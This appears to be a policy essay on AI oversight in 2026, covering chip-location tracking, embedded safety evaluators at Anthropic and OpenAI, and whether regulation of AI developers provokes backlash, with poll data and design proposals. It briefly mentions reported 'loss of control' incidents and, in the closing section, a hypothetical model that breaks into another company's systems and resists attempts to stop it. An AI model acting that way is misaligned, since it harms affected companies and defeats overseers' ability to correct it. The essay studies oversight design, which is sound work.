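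Nvidia changed its position too. Three days before the hearing, it said that customers outside the United States who rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track a chip's location for government audits. Its trade association had called this kind of tracking unworkable in March. The company may have wanted to catch smugglers, or to show that Congress didn't need a law.

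The Chip Security Act's progress is poor evidence that monitoring is easier to pass, because two of the three measures in the package are restrictions and the same scandal helped all three.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic promised in Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". Evaluators had long tested finished models from outside. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator could watch a model during training, talk to staff and check whether a company keeps its safety promises.

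Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, and each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that said evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has such business with Anthropic, as the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's evaluations.

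METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got better terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October, but Anthropic then became more flexible. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three will assess how well OpenAI controls its models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work.

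The table compares three of the agreements, using NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's account.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
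| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrowly defined categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
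| Other limits on publishing | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, though its other evaluators get less access. OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, which Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee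 who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. A short trial is a reasonable way to start, but it is still far from what Altman promised.

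The companies had several reasons to accept evaluators. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything, because some details would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. The companies had also just signed the White House accord, which committed them to independent outside checks, and the summer's incidents had made their own assurances less convincing. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit came two months after Altman's pledge and gave OpenAI another reason to follow through.

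Embedded evaluators would also burden a company much less than a pause. Reuters reported that AI companies were pitching them as a way to advance safely without slowing down. The offer may still be sincere, but a company facing calls to halt development would have reason to prefer evaluators even if it disliked having them around.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its independent evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or tell them to leave. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their evaluators, so the lack of open resistance is weak evidence of how the companies would react to evaluators chosen by a government.

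### Who objects to monitoring

Monitoring seems to provoke less opposition than restriction, and the objections come from a narrower group. Nvidia feared losing foreign customers and, later, control over its chips. The AI developers feared that evaluators would leak their secrets. Unlike the opponents of Clipper and SB 1047, neither found many allies among people with no money at stake. The loudest outside critics of embedded evaluation wanted the evaluators to have more access. A monitoring measure that intruded on ordinary people's lives, for example by letting officials read their conversations with a chatbot, would probably face a coalition like the one that opposed Clipper.

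Companies can also weaken monitoring without opposing it in public. A longer deadline or a list of approved employees attracts much less attention than a veto. When a company does object openly, the monitoring may have too few supporters to survive. OSHA dropped even its extra column in employers' injury logs, and Biden's reporting requirement ended with little protest.

A scandal can give the public a reason to care about an obscure measure, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. Before November 2026, few voters had heard of chip smuggling, so a senator who helped Nvidia risked little. Afterward, the same favor could look like helping China. But an executive's affair doesn't affect whether signal delay works or how long the Commerce Department needs to write a rule. The scandal helped bills that were already written and still contained most of the compromises of March 2026.

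If the defense bill becomes law with the March deadlines, the Commerce Department will have a year to decide how companies must prove where their chips are. Infobae reports that the options include sworn statements from the companies, the easiest kind of proof to falsify. Nvidia and its trade association can spend that year arguing for the weakest option, when most of the public has stopped paying attention.

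## Will oversight of AI developers provoke a backlash that weakens it?

Judging by the record up to December 2026, the backlash argument is a poor forecast for rules that make AI developers report and submit to checks, and a better one for restrictions that ordinary users would notice. The argument is about open resistance, but a rule can also be weakened without any public quarrel. For example, a year of quiet lobbying over how companies must locate their chips could weaken that requirement.

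### The argument at its strongest

Suppose Congress passed a law that stopped developers from training very large models without a license. Some of the richest companies in the world would immediately lose revenue, and people who use AI at work would wait longer for better models. The benefit would be a prevented disaster, which no senator could point to. The companies, along with startups, academics and open-source developers, would say that the law was handing the lead to China. After the next election, Congress could repeal the law and bar states and agencies from writing another, much as the repeal of the ergonomics rule barred OSHA from reissuing it. If dangerous models then arrived, the government would have less power over them than if it had only asked developers for reports.

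The argument is stronger for AI than for cars because AI is developing so quickly. Seat-belt rules took a decade or more to recover from the interlock. A gap that long in AI oversight could cover the whole period when oversight matters most, so even a temporary victory could be enough for the law's opponents.

### Harmful rules and unpopular rules

People who warn against AI regulation often mix two claims. One is that a rule will do harm while it is in force. The other is that it will lose support and leave less oversight behind.

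Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, mostly argues that rules do harm. He thinks governments neglect dangers beyond their borders or the next election, favor small organized groups, and want powerful weapons. His example is nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly. Civilian nuclear power stagnated, yet governments raced to build the most dangerous weapons in history.

Tabarrok also warns advocates of AI safety that their success could end up hurting their cause. In 1970 the American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. According to Tabarrok, the act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it obstructs projects that would reduce emissions.

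If Tabarrok is right, the environmental law did its damage by staying in force, so it isn't an example of backlash. A harmful rule does more damage the longer it lasts, whereas the backlash argument requires the rule to be weakened or repealed. The two problems also call for conflicting remedies. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, but it also gives opponents of a good rule a scheduled chance to end it.

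The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* consists of four short stories, three of them about direct harm:

- A safety researcher has to spend her time fixing a model's trouble recognizing faces with tattoos or piercings, because the regulator requires it, and can't investigate abilities that worry her more.
- A regulator refuses computing power for a harmless safety experiment but approves requests from military contractors, whose paperwork it understands.
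- A licensing law destroys open-source AI and leaves three companies in control of the economy.

The remaining story comes closer to the backlash argument. A hit film about killer AI frightens Congress into shutting down the American laboratories. Researchers move to India and Australia, and within four years the technology is back where it was, but in countries where the US government has no authority. Less oversight remains, as the fourth premise requires, but this is because the industry left, and nobody organized against the law or repealed it. The essay calls this exact outcome unlikely.

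Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments on Tabarrok's essay that advocates of regulation already know it often misfires but think the world is in even more danger without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He proposed specific measures rather than more AI regulation in general. His minimal proposal was that developers should tell the public what their internal systems can do, and publish a document explaining what goals and limits those systems are supposed to have and why anyone should believe they have them. His maximal proposal was a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each major training run.

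Another commenter objected that if governments care only about the next election, then companies care only about the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that a company's price depends on its future, and gave the example of a retiring farmer, who doesn't ruin soil he is about to sell. This argument works for soil because the buyer would pay less for a ruined farm, but it doesn't work well for a catastrophe whose victims mostly have no dealings with the developer.

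Richard Ngo raised the objection closest to a backlash. He wrote that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% had been natural allies of people who put it above 80%. But the rules that the more worried group wanted might themselves cause a catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Advocates who demanded such rules could lose allies before any law existed. Kokotajlo asked which serious proposals were that dangerous. Kokotajlo's own minimal proposal avoids most of these dangers, since a duty to publish information doesn't decide who may build AI. It could still waste safety researchers' time if it required the wrong information.

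### Who would feel the loss

Developers would feel almost any restriction, but other people would feel only those that change something for them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In it, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, and only 3% said it was extremely good for them. Many people would therefore notice losing AI tools, but few seem attached enough to fight for them yet.

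The block on Instagram and the experiment with students in Beijing also suggest that people react differently to losing a tool than to never getting a new one. A rule that delays the next model should therefore annoy the public less than one that withdraws a model people already use. The most likely AI equivalent of the seat-belt interlock is a small daily nuisance, such as an identity check at every login or a filter that refuses harmless questions.

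The histories of the press and the courts suggest a broader reaction, but they are only partly comparable. Newspapers and courts check the government, so people who own no newspaper and have no court case may still defend them for their own protection. With AI companies, the government does the checking, and few voters value the companies the way Vanberg's model requires them to value a court. In a December 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The survey was published by Demand Progress, a campaign group that favors regulation, but the numbers are so low that a neutral pollster would probably have found little trust too.

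AI does resemble the press in an important way, because people use it to write, learn and argue. A rule on what a model may answer would therefore restrict speech, and the government's political opponents would have reason to fear it. A developer can also act as a check on the state, as Anthropic tried to do when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance. And a power created for good reasons can pass to worse officials. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models governments' use of AI in their own administration and shows how a later government could learn to exploit the procedures meant to restrain it. A power to approve AI models would carry a similar risk.

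The comparison with the press and courts therefore applies to rules on what models say and who may use them, but hardly to duties to report break-ins or protect a model from theft, because those duties take nothing away from users.

### What the public says it wants

Since 2023, polls with quite differently worded questions have found large majorities in favor of caution on AI. The table compares polls reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

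| Reported by | Sample and date | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox | 1,001 voters, 2023 | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% to 8% |
| The Daily Beast | US public, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 12–15, 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
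| Los Angeles Times | US adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |

The 2026 poll offered a middle answer, so its lower figure doesn't mean that opinion softened. The question from the 2025 poll in The Daily Beast strongly favored one answer, since few people will choose mistakes. Fox News included the industry's best argument, competition with China, in its question, and respondents still favored caution by four to one. In the 2026 poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

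None of these questions described a particular law or its costs. When Fox News asked who should regulate AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So 61% wanted some part of government to do it, but they disagreed about which part. Opponents of a federal law could look for allies among those who preferred state regulation.

Survey experiments can show which features of a rule people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one proposal from each pair they saw. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments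 or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

When people had to choose between two proposals, they picked those that put safety first about 56% of the time and the others about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Their preferences for government control and for international rules were about a quarter as strong. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety and also favored government over companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left or right ideology made no difference. People rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale.

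These results suggest that the public would not revolt against AI regulation as such. They are weaker evidence about what would happen to an actual law, because respondents gave up nothing by supporting the proposals and nobody was campaigning against them. The experiment also didn't compare restrictions with monitoring, or ask about training frontier models. Children's health was also a popular cause, but the Federal Trade Commission still faced a backlash, in which the *Washington Post* called it a national nanny.

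*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal rules depended largely on whether they thought the European Union's existing rules went far enough, as Wlezien's thermostat model predicts. If a strong law passed and demand for more regulation then fell, companies would probably present the fall as a backlash, even if people were just satisfied with the law.

### How much voters care

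Few people who want AI regulated base their vote on it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October 2026 NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who found after the election that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. A post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes the pollster David Shor, who ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues that autumn, about the same as crime. AI had gained as much importance in one week as in the previous year.

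By contrast, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Both results can be accurate, because people could call several issues important in the exit poll but had to choose one in the October poll. Reason argues that data centers also mattered through electricity prices, since the cost of living was the leading concern. But it reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

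People can oppose data centers without supporting oversight of AI developers. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed having a data center in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, but those wins don't show that voters would support safety tests for AI models, which don't affect local water supplies.

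Voters who barely notice a reporting duty will neither protest against it nor defend it. A revolt like the one against the interlock is therefore unlikely, and the bigger danger is that the duty will be weakened with little public notice.

### When the industry fights back

The main opponents of AI oversight so far have been companies and investors, with some help from academics, open-source developers and the Trump administration. The industry itself is divided and has rival super PACs. By September 2026, Leading the Future had raised $125 million and Public First's super PAC had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

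The industry's resistance might lead to stricter rules. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that the companies' influence in Washington and documented harms would turn the public against them. Sam Altman had asked for regulation in 2023, but that month he told Congress there was no need for it. By September 2026 he was again agreeing that the industry should slow down.

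The campaign against Alex Bores is the best-documented test of this question. Leading the Future's attacks turned a local primary into a national story, and Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* says the attacks created a backlash that helped bring him more than $19 million from groups favoring AI safety. Bores lost by about four points, though his chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi had risen from 10% to 31%. The winner's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so part of Bores's gain presumably came from other candidates losing ground.

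Politicians have responded to public anger at the industry. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centers. He lost to a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only".

Industry resistance has raised money and attention for stricter rules, but it's hard to name a law it produced. The incidents of summer 2026 are a simpler explanation for much of the new demand for such rules. They also changed how people reacted to monitoring. When the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became known, Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he hadn't seen anyone inside or outside the companies object.

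### Whether officials would give way, and what would remain

Officials have already given way on AI several times, and popular support didn't stop them. New York's RAISE Act had 84% support in a June 2025 poll (Janssen 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*), but the governor cut its maximum penalty for a first violation by 90%. If 3% of voters would change their vote over AI rules, and one in ten of them heard about the reduced penalty, the governor would lose 0.3 percentage points, probably less than from a hostile advertising campaign.

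The third premise of the backlash argument is therefore quite likely to be true of any AI law that costs the companies a lot. Since the 2026 elections, officials have had more reason to fear looking friendly to the industry, but mainly over decisions that make the news.

The fourth premise has the least support. California ended up with more oversight after the fight over SB 1047, and the federal government had more access to new models after the June order than before it. The reporting duty created under Biden disappeared without much of a fight, so we can learn little about backlash from its loss.

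This record covers only about three years, though, and no government in the United States has yet enforced a strict law on frontier developers for long. A licensing law that stopped popular products could still provoke a backlash, as the interlock did. The record also can't show whether milder proposals would have done better.

### The same duty by statute or by letter

The June order imposed a severe restriction through an abrupt and secretive procedure, so it's hard to tell whether people were objecting to the restriction or the procedure. One way to separate the two is to imagine a rule requiring a company to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours whenever its AI model breaks into an outside computer system.

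Two reporting rules can require the same information from AI developers but be introduced differently. In one version, Congress publishes evidence about past break-ins, holds hearings and passes a statute that takes effect for every large developer six months later. In the other, the department sends each developer an unpublished letter one evening, cites evidence it won't show, and demands reports starting the next morning.

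| Premise | Statute | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| People feel a loss | Companies pay for the reports, but can prepare | Companies pay the same, have to scramble, and fear the next letter |
| They organize and gain allies | They have months to lobby, but a weak case to offer anyone else | They have no time beforehand, but many people dislike the secrecy |
| Officials give way | Congress may weaken the bill, but can undo the law only by passing another | One official can withdraw the letter overnight |
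| Less oversight remains | A repeal could forbid a new duty | Officials can send another letter, unless a court rules that they never had the power |

The second premise changes the most. Companies that oppose the letter can recruit people who like reporting but object to a government that hides its reasons, whereas companies that oppose the statute can argue only that reporting is expensive or might reveal secrets. Several critics of the June order held this view: they liked reporting but objected to the secrecy. Different groups can also agree to defend a public procedure, as in Weingast's game, because any of them could receive the next letter.

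The statute has some disadvantages. Companies have months to weaken it, and according to Laurin, people resist a rule most while its fate is uncertain. A letter takes effect at once, but its fate is uncertain too, because everyone knows that an official can withdraw it. The letter may still do less lasting damage if it fails, since officials who withdraw it keep the power to try again.

Officials could fairly reply that some dangers can't wait for hearings and that publishing the evidence might teach criminals how to exploit a flaw, but these points justify only temporary orders. Congress could make such orders expire after, say, 60 days unless the department published a summary of its reasons and an outside body with security clearance checked the unpublished evidence. The government could then still act quickly, and its critics would know when to expect an explanation.

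### Applying the design strategies to AI

Monitoring is a sensible place to begin because it takes nothing from users, which leaves companies with fewer allies in opposing it. Lawmakers can reduce opposition further by putting duties on developers rather than users, and by exempting small companies and academic researchers. Such exemptions are risky because a small model may also prove dangerous, as Newsom pointed out in his veto message. Setting a threshold that regulators can lower after publishing evidence would reduce that risk, but it would give companies just below the threshold a reason to oppose the law.

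A Stockholm-style trial could suit a reporting system. After a year, people could see how many incidents companies had reported, what the reports cost, and whether anyone had leaked them. Publishing some of the reports would also give the public a reason to care about a duty few people would otherwise know about.

Legislators could agree in advance on what would trigger restrictions. A law might, for example, require developers to have outside audits once any of them reports a model that broke into another company's systems and resisted attempts to stop it. Because the rule would be set before anyone knew which company would suffer first, a company that triggered the audits would find it harder to call them a political attack. Companies would still dispute whether an incident met the description, and a badly written trigger would give them a reason to hide incidents. Such a law would need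 penalties for concealment and protection for employees who report it.

The public would probably accept independent experts as overseers more readily than political appointees, because it has little trust in either party on AI. None of these methods proves that the rule is wise, and a government could use them just as well to protect the kind of misdirected rule that Tabarrok fears.

### The case for acting early

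A legislature worried about backlash might wait until a serious incident has made the public demand a law. Whether waiting makes sense depends partly on how soon the danger will come. As an invented example, suppose a law passed now has a 30% chance of repeal after one year, the same law passed two years from now has a 10% chance, and a repealed law never comes back.

| Years from now that matter | Average years of oversight if the law passes now | Average years if it passes in two years |
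|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Someone who expects the greatest danger within ten years should prefer to act now, even though the early law is three times as likely to be repealed, while someone who expects it much later has a reason to wait. If repealed laws sometimes return, as seat-belt rules did, acting early looks better over any period. People therefore disagree about the risk of backlash partly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

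Waiting could also make a backlash more likely. Each year more people rely on AI in their work, so a later restriction would take more away from them. Companies will have more to spend on fighting it if their revenue keeps growing. And a legislature that waits for a disaster may act in panic, as Congress does in the story about the film. That story is a good argument against a ban passed in fear, and also an argument for passing a moderate law first.

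The best objection to acting early is that nobody yet knows what the rules should require. In one of the essay's stories, Congress passed safety regulations that became obsolete when a new technique was invented. This objection is stronger against early restrictions than against early reporting requirements, because an outdated restriction can forbid the safer method, while an outdated report only wastes some time. Requiring reports now would also give legislators the evidence they need to write a restriction later or decide that they don't need one.
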